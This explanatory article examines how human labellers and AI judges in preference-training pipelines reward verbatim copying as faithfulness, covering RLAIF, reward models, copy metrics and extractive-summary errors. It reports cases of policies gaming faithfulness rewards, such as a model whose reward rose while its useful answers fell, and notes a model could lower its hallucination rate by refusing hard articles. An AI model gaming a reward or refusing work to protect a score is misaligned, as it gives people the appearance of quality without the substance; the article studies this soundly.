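# When AI judges mistake verbatim copying for faithfulness in preference data

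## Copying, faithfulness and AI-made preferences

Language models summarise documents, answer questions about them and write reports from search results. Readers need these texts to be faithful, meaning that they say only what the sources support. Developers train models to be faithful by scoring their outputs and reinforcing the ones that score well. Human scoring is slow and expensive, so another model now often does the scoring.

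A document nearly always supports a sentence copied from it word for word, so a model can earn a high faithfulness score by repeating its source without condensing it or showing any understanding of it. This problem predates AI feedback. In a 2019 OpenAI experiment, human labellers comparing summaries ended up rewarding copying.

### One passage, three summaries

Here is a short news item, made up for illustration:

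The town council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Lane bridge for repairs. Engineers found cracks in two of its supports in March and said the work could not wait. Buses will take the ring road until the bridge reopens in October. The repairs will cost £400,000.

And here are three summaries of it:

- Extract: "The town council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Lane bridge for repairs."
- Accurate paraphrase: "Mill Lane bridge is shutting because two of its supports are cracked, and buses face a detour until October."
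- Inaccurate paraphrase: "Mill Lane bridge is shutting because buses cracked two of its supports, and drivers face a detour until October."

The extract is *extractive*, meaning that it consists of passages copied from the source. Both paraphrases are *abstractive*, meaning that they put the content in new words. Real summaries fall anywhere between the two. *Newsroom* (Grusky, Naaman and Artzi, 2018) collected 1.3 million summaries from 38 news publishers and found that some outlets copy long strings from their articles while others mostly rewrite.

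The extract is also the opening sentence of the story. The standard extractive baseline, *lead-3*, similarly uses the first three sentences of a document as its summary. On the bridge story, it would keep everything except the cost. Grusky and colleagues, who spell it "Lede-3", found this crude method competitive with the best systems of 2018.

The extract and the accurate paraphrase are both *faithful*, but the inaccurate paraphrase is not, because the story gives no cause for the cracks. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) define a hallucination as any part of a summary that the document does not support. They explicitly exempt paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document. By their definitions, the claim about the buses is an intrinsic hallucination, because it recombines material from the story. Adding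 the bridge's age from another source would be an extrinsic hallucination.

*Factual truth* is separate from faithfulness. Suppose the newspaper miscounted and the engineers had found cracks in three supports. A summary that repeats the newspaper's count of two would then be faithful but false. A summary can also be true but unfaithful. In an example from Maynez and colleagues, a model correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article never mentions the year. Such correct additions were rare in their study of 500 BBC articles, where more than 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were wrong.

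The last quality is *informativeness*, which Grusky and colleagues measured by asking raters how well a summary captures the key points of the article. The extract does badly on this because it leaves out the cracks, the detour and the reopening date. The accurate paraphrase includes all three and is only five words longer. A judge who considers faithfulness alone should call the two a tie, and a judge looking for the better summary would have good reason to pick the paraphrase. Choosing the extract on the grounds that it is more faithful would be a mistake.

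### How AI feedback trains a model

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human labellers in reinforcement learning from human feedback with a language model. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts, among other tasks.

To generate preferences with AI, Lee and colleagues gave an off-the-shelf language model instructions, a post and two candidate summaries, then recorded the probabilities it assigned to answering "1" and "2". After normalisation these might be 0.6 and 0.4. Models sometimes favour a candidate because of its place in the prompt (*candidate-order bias*), so they ran every comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, and averaged the results. The records of which output the model judged better, and by how much, are *preference data*.

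The next stage fits a *reward model*, which takes a post and a single summary and returns a number. Call its scores for the two candidates r₁ and r₂. A softmax turns them into a probability that the first is better:

p = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Training then minimises the cross-entropy between p and the label, here −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p). This is smallest at p = 0.6, which requires r₁ to exceed r₂ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The calculation does not include the labeller's reasons. If the labelling model tended to prefer summaries that share long strings with the post, the reward model could easily learn to score summaries by string overlap.

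Then the *policy*, the model under training, writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring text more likely. In one widely used algorithm, GRPO, the policy writes several answers to the same prompt. An answer's "advantage" is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and it applies equally to every word in the answer. Scores of 2, 4, 4 and 6 would give advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Many set-ups add a *KL penalty* to limit how far the policy's output distribution drifts from the starting model's.

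Some variants drop the reward model. Lee and colleagues also had the labelling model rate each new summary directly from 1 to 10. They averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each, and rescaled the result to run from −1 to 1. This avoids the problem that reward models become less accurate as the policy's writing moves away from the examples they were trained on. Another method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

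AI feedback is attractive because it can match human feedback at a lower cost. Human evaluators preferred RLAIF summaries to those of a model without reinforcement learning 71% of the time, compared with 73% for summaries from a model trained on human feedback. The two methods tied when compared directly. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

More recent pipelines use one AI judge to train another. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, grade outputs from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges on roughly 164,000 of these graded examples, then used the smaller judges' scores as rewards in GRPO. They mostly scored outputs individually because pairwise comparison requires far more computation in GRPO. In such a pipeline, a bias toward copied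 text could pass from the large model to the small judge and then to the policy, even if no person asked for it.

### Judges, checkers and reward models

An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to score or compare outputs. The prompt sets the criterion, which may be faithfulness, helpfulness or simply overall quality. Two studies that use the same model as a judge but prompt it differently may therefore measure different things.

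A *consistency checker* has the narrower job of estimating whether a source supports a given sentence or summary. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, uses one for its public leaderboard. The checker returns a number between 0 and 1, and Vectara counts anything below 0.5 as a hallucination. Other checkers are less direct. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) generates questions from the summary, has a second model answer them from the source document, and measures how well those answers match the summary's. In the bridge story, the inaccurate paraphrase would answer a question about what cracked the supports with "buses", and the article would have no matching answer.

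The reward model differs from both because nobody asks it a question. Its score reflects whatever regularities separated the preferred outputs from the rejected ones in its training data, and faithfulness may be one of many.

Researchers use these terms loosely. Liu and colleagues, for instance, apply "LLM-judge" to both prompted judges and reward models. But the difference between a checker and a judge affects what counts as an error. A checker's question has a right answer, so researchers can test its verdicts against sentences that people have labelled. They can't test a judge's overall preference this way, and favouring quotation may be reasonable when the reader wants it.

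Any of these models can supply the reward. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) worked with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers a question from passages that a search step has fetched. Their baseline reward is the fraction of sentences in the answer that a checker finds supported. They used LLM judges separately, to compare whole answers after training.

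### Measuring how much a text copies

Grusky and colleagues supplied the two measures that most later work uses. Their procedure goes through the summary from left to right. At each word it looks for the longest run, starting there, that also occurs in the source. If it finds one, it records the run as a copied fragment and jumps to the word after it. Otherwise it marks the word as new and moves on. Writing |f| for the length of a fragment in words and |S| for the length of the summary:

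coverage = Σ |f| / |S|

density = Σ |f|² / |S|

Coverage is the fraction of the summary's words that belong to copied fragments, including fragments of only one word. Density is the average length of the copied fragment that each word in the summary belongs to, with new words counting as zero. The density formula squares each fragment's length because every word in a fragment contributes the fragment's full length, so an eight-word fragment adds eight for each of its eight words.

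A 20-word summary that contains copied fragments of 8 and 6 words has a coverage of 14/20 = 0.70 and a density of (8² + 6²)/20 = 5.0. A 20-word summary that shares 14 scattered single words with its source has the same coverage, but its density is only 14/20 = 0.7. The first summary consists mostly of copied phrases, while the second may be an ordinary paraphrase that reuses names and common words.

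A stricter measure, the *copy share* of a text, ignores short matches. It is the fraction of the text's words that lie inside verbatim matches of at least a set length. Pham and colleagues set the minimum at five words and classify a sentence as copied when its copy share is at least one half. Any other sentence is an *authored sentence*, one the model wrote itself. The table applies all three measures to the examples so far and to one more, discussed below the table.

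| Text | Words | Coverage | Density | Copy share (matches of 5+ words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge story, extract | 14 | 1.00 | 14.0 | 1.00 |
| Bridge story, accurate paraphrase | 19 | 0.58 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Bridge story, inaccurate paraphrase | 19 | 0.58 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Fragments of 8 and 6 words | 20 | 0.70 | 5.0 | 0.70 |
| 14 scattered single words | 20 | 0.70 | 0.7 | 0 |
| "Oldest person" sentence | 10 | 1.00 | 5.2 | 0.60 |

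The accurate and inaccurate paraphrases score the same on all three measures, which count strings and give no information about whether a claim is right.

The last row shows the reverse case, a false sentence made entirely of words from the source. Durmus and colleagues quote an article reporting that the world's oldest person, born on March 5, 1898, had died a few weeks after turning 117. A summarisation model combined the two facts into "The world's oldest person has died on March 5, 1898." The sentence consists of two fragments from the article, of six and four words, and would even count as copied under the five-word rule. When Grusky and colleagues introduced density as a complement to coverage, they had warned that source words in a new order can express ideas that the source does not contain.

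String matching also misses some copying. Changing every fifth word of a copied passage leaves no five-word match, so the copy share drops to zero even though the text is plainly derivative. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that their test counts close paraphrases as authored.

Coverage on its own can also mislead because a longer source contains more of the words any summary might use. *A Large-Scale Multi-Document Summarization Dataset from the Wikipedia Current Events Portal* (2020) shows that coverage rises when the source collection includes more articles, even though the summaries stay the same. Comparing coverage across sources of very different lengths is therefore unsafe.

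In *SCURank* (Wang, Lin and Kao, 2026), human-written summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles had a coverage of 0.81 and a density of 2.07. Summaries by large language models came close, at 0.83 and 2.70. Small models trained to imitate the large ones copied much more, with coverage between 0.93 and 0.98 and density between about 6 and 18. Density separates the groups far better than coverage, because roughly four in five words of an ordinary human summary already occur in the article, which leaves coverage little room to rise.

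### Three errors under one name

"Mistaking copying for faithfulness" can mean three different things, and evidence for one of them does little to establish the others.

A judge may accept a misleading extract as faithful. *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) gives an example from a CNN article about Mount Everest. The article opens by saying that most climbers fail to reach the summit, adds that they do leave their rubbish behind, and continues "That's why" an Indian army team plans to go up and collect it. One system copied the opening sentence and the "That's why" sentence but skipped the rubbish in between, so the climbers' failure appears to be the reason for the clean-up. Human annotators found this or a related problem in 30.3% of 1,600 extractive summaries, though many of these problems were gaps, such as a pronoun with nothing to refer to, rather than outright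 falsehoods.

To show that a judge makes this error, researchers need extracts that people have compared with the full document and marked as misleading, along with the judge's verdicts on the same extracts. Existing automatic scores cannot replace the human labels. Four of the five that Zhang and colleagues tried had little or no correlation with the annotators' findings.

The *paraphrase penalty* is the reverse fault, in which a checker gives a reworded claim a lower faithfulness score even though the source supports it equally well. Comparing a checker's average scores on copied and reworded text can't show whether it has this fault, because rewording also introduces real mistakes. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, sorted training summaries into four groups by coverage and trained a model on each. On a headline-writing task, human annotators judged the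 most abstractive model's output faithful 71.8% of the time and the most extractive model's 89.2% of the time, so a checker would be right to score the extractive model higher.

Showing that a checker mistakes copying for faithfulness requires pairs of sentences that differ in wording but agree in meaning. Ladhak and colleagues give an example close to this, from an article on outsourcing work. Their most abstractive model wrote "Conduct an initial search for qualified contractors and freelancers", and their most extractive model wrote "Look for contractors and freelancers to bid on the work", using only words found in the article. If people confirm that the source supports both sentences and a checker still scores the reworded one lower, the checker is penalizing rewording. Where matched pairs are not available, the next best test is to compare systems at equal levels of copying, as Ladhak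 and colleagues did.

Even when every faithfulness verdict is correct, people can misuse the verdicts by treating them as measures of overall quality. A checker should pass the bridge extract because it is faithful, but that pass does not show that the extract is a good summary. To keep quality from influencing judgments of faithfulness, Maynez and colleagues firmly told their annotators to assess only hallucination and disregard how good the summary was. This is sound practice for measuring faithfulness, but the resulting labels do not show how useful a summary is.

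Detecting this substitution requires evidence beyond the faithfulness score, about whether the answer is complete, correct and what readers want. Some evaluations include such a check. Vectara reports how often each model agrees to summarise, since a model could keep its hallucination rate low by refusing the difficult articles. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) also have their judges disqualify answers that stick to the document but fail to address the user's request. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which reuses the prompts, describes the test as covering long answers about documents of up to 32,000 tokens in fields such as finance, medicine and law. Disqualification lowered the models' scores by only 1% to 5%.

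That modest gap describes models answering a benchmark's questions. Training directly on a faithfulness score can produce a much wider one. Pham and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model this way, with no KL penalty. Its reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9 out of 100, while its rate of giving the expected short answers fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. A more accurate checker alone would not have prevented the fall, because the passages do support most of what a model copies from them.

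## Human labellers who rewarded copying

A policy can learn to copy even when people supply all the preferences. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI discovered this by accident in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to write the summaries that human labellers liked best. The model ended up copying whole sentences from the source, even though it lacked the built-in copying mechanism that some earlier summarisers had.

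### The experiment

The team used two datasets. TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") consists of Reddit posts, each with a short summary written by the poster. CNN/Daily Mail consists of news articles, with the bullet-point highlights from the two websites as summaries. Researchers call these human-written summaries *references*.

Labellers from the company Scale AI read each text alongside four candidate summaries and chose the best. Under their brief instructions, a good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, while a bad one included information that was not in the text. A news summary was also bad if it contained a quotation that did not appear verbatim in the article. The instructions did not discourage copying, and the rule about quotations gave labellers a reason to look for exact matches.

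The team trained a reward model on up to 60,000 of these choices. The policy then generated two million summaries, which the reward model scored, with a KL penalty for drifting from the original GPT-2. Labellers kept judging the policy's newest summaries throughout, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times on the growing set of choices.

The table compares the resulting model with three others and with the references. The supervised model learned to imitate references, and the combined model started from it and then went through preference training. The copying figures come from OpenAI's blog post *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). The researchers judged accuracy themselves, on 30 texts from each collection.

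| Summaries | Sentences copied whole, Reddit | Sentences copied whole, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with no further training | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Combined | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Preference training only | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| References | 1% | 3% | – | – |

The model trained only on preferences was somewhat selective about what it copied. On news, 78% of its summaries began with the article's first three words. That share fell to 1.4% for articles that opened with a label such as "Winner:". On Reddit, the rate fell from 28% to 0.2% when a post began with "hi", "okay" or something similar. But GPT-2 also skipped such openings before fine-tuning, so Ziegler and colleagues could not show that the reward model had learned anything beyond rewarding copying.

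### What the labellers preferred

The team then ran head-to-head comparisons on 1,024 texts from each collection, with three labellers voting on each. The copying model, trained on 60,000 human choices, beat the reference summaries on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. Lead-3, which uses the first three sentences of the text as the summary, beat the references on 97% and 89%. Labellers also preferred lead-3 to the copying model, by 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news.

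The individual percentages are noisy. On Reddit, for example, the model trained on 60,000 labels beat one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time. But noise of that size can't explain results like 96% and 97%.

### Accuracy or a shortcut

One of two explanations Ziegler and colleagues offered is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. GPT-2 copied occasionally from the start, and its copied summaries were accurate, so labellers doing their job properly would have reinforced the copying. The models that paraphrased did it badly, often swapping names or splicing sentences together in ways that changed the meaning.

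A rough calculation shows how much accuracy alone could explain. Suppose labellers always chose an accurate summary over an inaccurate one, and tossed a coin when both were accurate or both were inaccurate. If the copying model is accurate with probability a and its rival with probability b, the copying model should win with probability

1/2 + (a − b)/2

On Reddit, a is 26/30 and the combined model's b is 11/30, which gives a predicted figure of 75%, compared with an actual figure of 80%. The next table repeats the calculation for the other rivals, with b set to 1 for the references because the researchers wrote in the blog post that they found them accurate.

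| Copying model against | Reddit, predicted | Reddit, actual | News, predicted | News, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with no further training | 83% | 96% | 88% | 91% |
| Supervised | 80% | 97% | 67% | 80% |
| Combined | 75% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| References | 43% | 96% | 48% | 84% |

The predictions are too low by 3 to 17 points against the other models, which is tolerable for such a crude rule and small samples. They are too low by much more against the references, by 53 points on Reddit and 36 on news. Even if every reference were wrong, the Reddit prediction would reach only 93%, which is still too low. The news prediction would match the result only if fewer than three in ten references were accurate.

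Labellers who preferred copied summaries to GPT-2's garbled paraphrases were following their instructions. Their preference for copies over the reference summaries is harder to explain. The researchers thought the references were accurate and captured the overall message better than the copies did, so labellers who rejected them were apparently applying some other standard.

The second explanation is that labellers used copying as a quick check. OpenAI described this rule as "if the summary copies, then select it." It would let labellers work fast, and it would disadvantage reference summaries, which almost never repeat a full sentence. Such a habit would also have been hard to catch, because Scale typically had about half an hour to return each label and OpenAI often discovered drops in quality only after a training run had finished.

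The evidence for this shortcut is indirect, since the researchers inferred it from the labellers' choices. Lead-3's win over the copying model may add little support, even though the top of a text is the easiest place to check. If lead-3 is always accurate, the formula above predicts that it would win 57% of the time on Reddit and 52% on news, not far from the actual 55% and 60%.

When choosing among four Reddit summaries, two labellers picked the same one 46% of the time, two researchers 61%, and a labeller and a researcher 38%, compared with 25% by chance. Labellers agreed more with one another than with the researchers, as they would if they shared a shortcut, but the 38% has a margin of error of five points. The paper's main text also contradicts its appendix by giving the rate between labellers and researchers as 46%.

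Later research makes the shortcut more plausible. According to *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), the slowest part of checking a summary is finding the relevant evidence in the document. A copied sentence removes most of that work. People also seem to skip checks when they can. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), Zhang, Feng and Zhou had five language models check summaries sentence by sentence on four benchmarks. All five models objected to at least one sentence in 2% to 40% of the summaries that people had marked faithful, depending on the benchmark. A person then rechecked a sample of the disputed sentences and confirmed 50% to 89% of the errors. The study did not test whether copying makes people less careful, so it supports only the general point that a human "faithful" label may rest on an overall impression.

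AI labellers that developers train or prompt to imitate human ones could pick up the same shortcut.

### The second attempt

OpenAI tried again the following year, when Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters on about 65,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). They blamed the earlier result on a mismatch between what the researchers wanted and what the labellers had evaluated, and most of their changes concerned the labellers.

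OpenAI collected the labels for *Learning to summarize with human feedback* in large batches instead of continuously, which left time to check them. It hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, regardless of how many summaries they evaluated. New labellers went through training, and the researchers answered questions in a shared chat room and held video calls. Before comparing two summaries, labellers wrote down what they took each one to mean without having seen the post, so they couldn't do this step by matching strings.

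The instructions also changed, asking labellers to consider six qualities in descending order of weight: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Copying was not on the list, but a summary that missed the point of the post now failed on essence, however accurate it was. Labellers also distinguished accuracy from coverage when they scored individual summaries. In one post, the writer complained about a boyfriend who neglected his studies and their relationship for a video game. A summary that copied the first two sentences said only that the couple had been together for a year and that it had been great. It received 7 out of 7 for accuracy, 1 for coverage and 2 overall.

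Labellers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time on a subset of the comparisons, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. These figures are for choices between two summaries, where random guessing would produce 50% agreement, so they are not directly comparable with the 2019 rates.

Copying fell, though the two studies measured it differently. Stiennon and colleagues counted the share of adjacent word pairs in a summary that also appear in the source in the same order. On Reddit, the 6.7-billion-parameter model scored 61% before it was taught to summarise, 49% after supervised training and 46% after training on human feedback. But for the smaller model, human feedback raised the figure from 49% to 53%. In 2019, by contrast, preference training had raised whole-sentence copying on Reddit from 4% to 71%.

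Better labelling may not be the main reason the 2020 policies copied less. They started from a supervised model, and the KL penalty kept them close to it. The 2019 combined model also started from a supervised model, and it copied only 6% of its Reddit sentences even though its labels came from the original process. Neither study trained models from the same starting point with both kinds of labels, so the effect of the labelling changes alone is unknown.

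Labellers still had a mild preference for copied wording. When the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model wrote two summaries of the same post, they chose the one with more copying 58% of the time. The researchers did so 62% of the time, with a margin of error of about four points. Careful readers can therefore also have some preference for copying, perhaps because the summary that stayed closer to the post was more often right. For summaries from the larger model after human feedback, labellers chose the one with more copying 53% of the time, which is close to chance.

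The new reward models also responded to more than shared words. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, which leaves nearly all the words in place, the reward models scored the original higher 93% to 97% of the time.

### Were the references bad?

On news, the better-trained labellers still preferred lead-3 to the references, giving it an average of 6.23 out of 7 for overall quality, compared with 5.54 for the references. This worried Stiennon and colleagues, who investigated and reported the results in an appendix.

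Much of the gap came from length. Lead-3 summaries averaged 475 characters and the references 314, and longer summaries tended to score higher because they covered more. After scores were statistically adjusted for length, lead-3 scored 5.68, only slightly above the references.

The researchers also read a sample of 143 comparisons. Labellers had preferred lead-3 by three points or more in 20 of them, and the reference by a similar margin in only seven. Of the 20 references that lost to lead-3, 13 left out a key point of the article, often because the highlights were meant for readers who had already seen the headline. Ten contained information that was not in the article. The researchers concluded that the labellers' judgments were reasonable.

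Other evaluations found similar results. In *SummEval* (2020), three experts rated summaries of 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles from 1 to 5. Lead-3, which copies an article's first three sentences, beat the reference summaries on all four criteria, including consistency with the article (4.98 against 4.47) and coherence (4.16 against 3.26). Many references contained stray links and teasers for other stories, or ran separate bullet points together into a paragraph. Copying alone did not guarantee a high score, since two systems that extracted sentences from different parts of the article scored only 3.22 and 3.28 for coherence. Several abstractive models matched or beat lead-3 on relevance.

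Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) ran something close to the missing control in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*. They hired freelance writers to summarize news articles and compared the results with summaries by an OpenAI model, Instruct Davinci. The two sets had almost the same average length, but the model copied far more, with a density of 12.1 against 2.07 for the writers. Annotators liked the two sets equally overall, although individual tastes varied. One annotator who had also worked as a writer, and whose own summaries were highly abstractive, preferred the model's summaries 57% of the time. The overwhelming preference for copied text disappeared when the alternative was competent human summaries.

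Poor references and labellers' shortcuts can also affect the same ratings. *Cross-lingual Transfer of Abstractive Summarizer to Less-resource Language* (2020) describes a small study in which eight people rated summaries of ten articles and found the references less accurate than the generated summaries. The researchers noted that the references contained facts that readers couldn't verify in the articles. They also suspected that their model's tendency to select and paraphrase sentences made its summaries seem to overlap with the articles more than they did.

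The 2019 set-up may have made the references look even worse. Ziegler and colleagues cut each text to 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), so long articles lost their endings. A reference written for the full article could mention something from the missing part, and a labeller would reasonably have thought it was made up.

For news, poor references explain much of what seemed strange in 2019, and opening sentences also often summarise news well. Poor references are a weaker explanation for Reddit. Stiennon and colleagues found that simple extracts did badly there, and the reward models trained on their labellers' choices scored the reference above lead-3 in 56% to 63% of cases, whereas the 2019 labellers had preferred lead-3 97% of the time. Part of that reversal may come from the data, because the 2020 team filtered out low-quality posts and very short summaries, and the 2019 team did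 not adjust its comparisons for length. But the 2019 team had looked at the unfiltered Reddit references and thought them better than the copies, so the labellers' shortcut is the most likely explanation for much of the Reddit result.

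## What copying does and does not guarantee

The labellers who trusted copied text in 2019 were relying on a useful cue, because sentences copied from a source contain errors far less often than sentences a model writes itself. But the meaning of copied words can depend on text that the copy leaves out, and even an accurate extract may be a poor answer.

### Copied sentences are usually supported

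Pham and colleagues measured the gap on four open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, before training any of them for faithfulness. They gave each model questions with retrieved passages, sampled eight answers per question, and had a checker decide whether the passages supported each sentence of an answer. The table averages the results over the four models.

| Question set | Authored sentences without support | Copied sentences without support | Ratio |
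|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA (factual questions that need long answers) | 19.5% | 5.8% | 3.4 |
| RAGTruth (questions from a hallucination corpus) | 10.0% | 4.3% | 2.3 |
| ClapNQ (search queries) | 6.5% | 2.0% | 3.3 |
| ELI5 (Reddit requests for simple explanations) | 26.8% | 6.0% | 4.4 |

An automatic checker might be biased towards copied text, so the human labels in RAGTruth are stronger evidence. Annotators marked errors in model responses containing 131,087 sentences. They found errors in 12.2% of authored sentences and 1.9% of copied ones. The error rate fell steadily as copying increased, from 13.7% in the tenth of sentences with the least copying to 0.6% in the tenth with the most.

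Copied sentences can contain errors, partly because a sentence counts as copied when only half of its words match the source. In the bridge story, for example, a model might write "Engineers found cracks in two of its supports in March after a lorry struck the bridge." Ten of the 16 words match the source verbatim, so the sentence counts as copied, even though the model invented the lorry.

Long, Wu and colleagues' *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) found a similar pattern in the question-answering part of RAGTruth. Of the six models that answered its 839 questions, those with higher coverage and density had fewer annotated hallucinations. The researchers concluded that models should copy deliberately, and argued that "copied content itself serves as direct evidence of faithfulness."

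Neither comparison shows that rewording causes the errors. A model may copy when a passage answers the question directly and write its own sentences when the passages offer little help. Pham and colleagues found the widest gap on ELI5, where the models copied little and the retrieved passages are often of little use for answering the question.

*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) provides a closer comparison. GPT-4 answered questions using word-for-word quotations, then rewrote each answer as a full paraphrase and as a condensed version that could drop details and draw conclusions, so all three versions rested on the same evidence. Human annotators judged 90.3% of sentences in the quoted answers to be fully supported by their citations, compared with 88.7% in the paraphrases and 85.2% in the condensed versions.

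These rates also count sentences with no citation, which made up two-thirds of the failures in the quoted answers, so they are not directly comparable with the rates from Pham and colleagues. Still, rewording made the results only a few points worse when a capable model had already chosen its evidence. Much of the gap in the table may come from how weaker models find and use evidence rather than from an unavoidable effect of rewording.

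### How accurate quotations mislead

A verbatim match shows that the source contains the copied words in the same order, but not what "he" or "that" referred to or how the source connected one sentence to the next.

*Extractive is not Faithful* is the most detailed study of problems in extractive summaries. Zhang and colleagues ran 16 extractive systems on 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles. Most of the systems selected whole sentences, and all the summaries kept the order of the original. Four annotators trained in language processing spent about three months checking the 1,600 resulting summaries for five types of problem, and found at least one in 484 of them (30.3%).

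The last column of the table says whether the article *entails* the summary, meaning that what the summary says follows from the article.

| Problem | What happens in the summary | Share of summaries | Entailed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | A word such as "they" or "that" refers to something different from what it meant in the article | 3.9% | No |
| Incomplete coreference | Such a word has no clear referent | 15.4% | Yes |
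| Incorrect discourse | A linking word or sentence fragment attaches to the wrong text and implies a false connection | 1.1% | No |
| Incomplete discourse | A linking word or fragment lacks the text it depends on | 10.7% | Yes |
| Other misleading information | The selection creates a false impression in some other way | 4.9% | Yes |

Two annotators labelled each summary independently and then settled their differences on the first four types. The last type is more subjective, and Zhang and colleagues counted a summary only if both annotators still considered it misleading. At least one annotator considered 149 summaries misleading, but both agreed on only 79.

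Three systems' summaries of the Mount Everest article illustrate the first four types. The summary that made the climbers' failure look like the reason for the clean-up has incorrect coreference, because the "that" in "That's why" now refers to the wrong fact.

Another system selected clauses instead of whole sentences. Its summary opened with "That's why" but gave no reason, which is an incomplete coreference. It then placed "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", so the climbers seemed to have died while collecting rubbish. According to the article, they died trying to climb the mountain. The discourse is incorrect even though every word comes from the article.

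The third summary began "But they do leave their trash." A reader can't tell who "they" are or what "but" contrasts with, so both the coreference and the discourse are incomplete.

Most of these systems predate large language models, which can write transitions between quotations but can introduce errors in doing so. Long and colleagues tested one prompt that told models to select relevant sentences and put them in order, and another that also allowed short transitions between them. With the transitions, all four models received higher faithfulness scores from two automatic checkers than with a conventional abstractive prompt. But an LLM judge that compared answers for two kinds of hallucination, "Twist" and "Causal", ranked the answers with transitions below the conventional ones for three of the four models. Answers without transitions did better than the conventional ones on both measures.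 The transitions therefore probably introduced the hallucinations, though the evidence for this is an LLM judge's opinion.

When a capable model chooses quotations to answer a question, it seems to take few of them seriously out of context. Worledge and colleagues found that only three of 1,383 citations in quoted answers failed to support the sentence they accompanied, compared with 23 of 998 in the condensed answers. All three failures were quotations out of context. In one, a user asked about the right to property under India's constitution, and the model quoted a statement that the source had not endorsed, because it came from an exam question asking students which of several statements were correct. However, the test was lenient. A citation passed if it supported at least one claim in the sentence, so a pronoun without a referent would usually have gone unnoticed.

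### Are incomplete extracts unfaithful?

A critic could object that the 30.3% figure depends on a broad definition of unfaithfulness. If faithfulness means entailment, only incorrect coreference and incorrect discourse count as errors. Annotators found incorrect coreference in 63 summaries and incorrect discourse in 18. Some summaries may have had both, so the rate under this stricter definition is between 3.9% and 5.1%.

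By that standard, copying performs very well. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which about 30% of abstractive summaries from the same news collection were not entailed by their articles. Another study they cite found 42% unfaithful, under a definition that included coreference, discourse and grammar errors. Both studies examined models from before 2022, so the comparison may overstate extraction's advantage over current models.

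Zhang and colleagues accept that the entailed problems are less severe and that separating them would be reasonable. Some are close to harmless. One summary reports that a utility regulator fined Pacific Gas & Electric, then continues "According to its website, PG&E has 5.4 million electric customers". "Its" could refer to the regulator or the company, but few readers would be misled about anything important.

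An article on a steak-eating contest describes a 124-pound woman easily beating teams of football players and wrestlers. One system kept the description of the men, the remark that the contest "wasn't even close", and the line about more than 13 pounds of steak, and left out the woman. Each sentence is accurate, but together they suggest that the men won.

The boundary between the categories can also be unclear. In an article about newborn quintuplets, CNN wrote that early news reports had called them the first all-female quintuplets born in the US, then corrected those reports with a case from 1959. A system that extracts clauses kept only "the Busby girls were the first all-female quintuplets". Because the summary omits "born in the U.S.", Zhang and colleagues classify this as incomplete discourse, a type they treat as entailed. But the summary also omits the attribution to early reports,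 and the article contradicts the claim that remains.

It makes sense to keep the types separate when testing a judge. A judge that rates the summary about the 200 dead climbers as faithful is clearly wrong, but one that accepts an unexplained "its" may only be using a narrower definition of faithfulness. The misleading selections fall in between, and a judge that checks each sentence separately will probably miss them, because the false impression comes from the sentences in combination.

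### Why the first three sentences rarely mislead

Lead-3 had the fewest problems, with five in 100 summaries. The two worst systems were "oracles", which choose text to match the human-written reference summary as closely as possible. The one that chose whole sentences had 63 problems and the one that chose clauses had 104. Nobody could use an oracle in practice, because it needs to see the reference first. Without these two, the average falls from 36 problems per 100 summaries to 29.

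Lead-3 does well because it keeps the first three sentences of an article together. Most pronouns and linking words depend on something a sentence or two earlier, and Lead-3 omits nothing that comes before the sentences it keeps. Problems arise mainly when the third sentence needs the fourth to complete it. The oracles often took sentences from the middle of an article without the text that explained them. Cutting sentences into clauses created more joins, and so more chances for a false connection.

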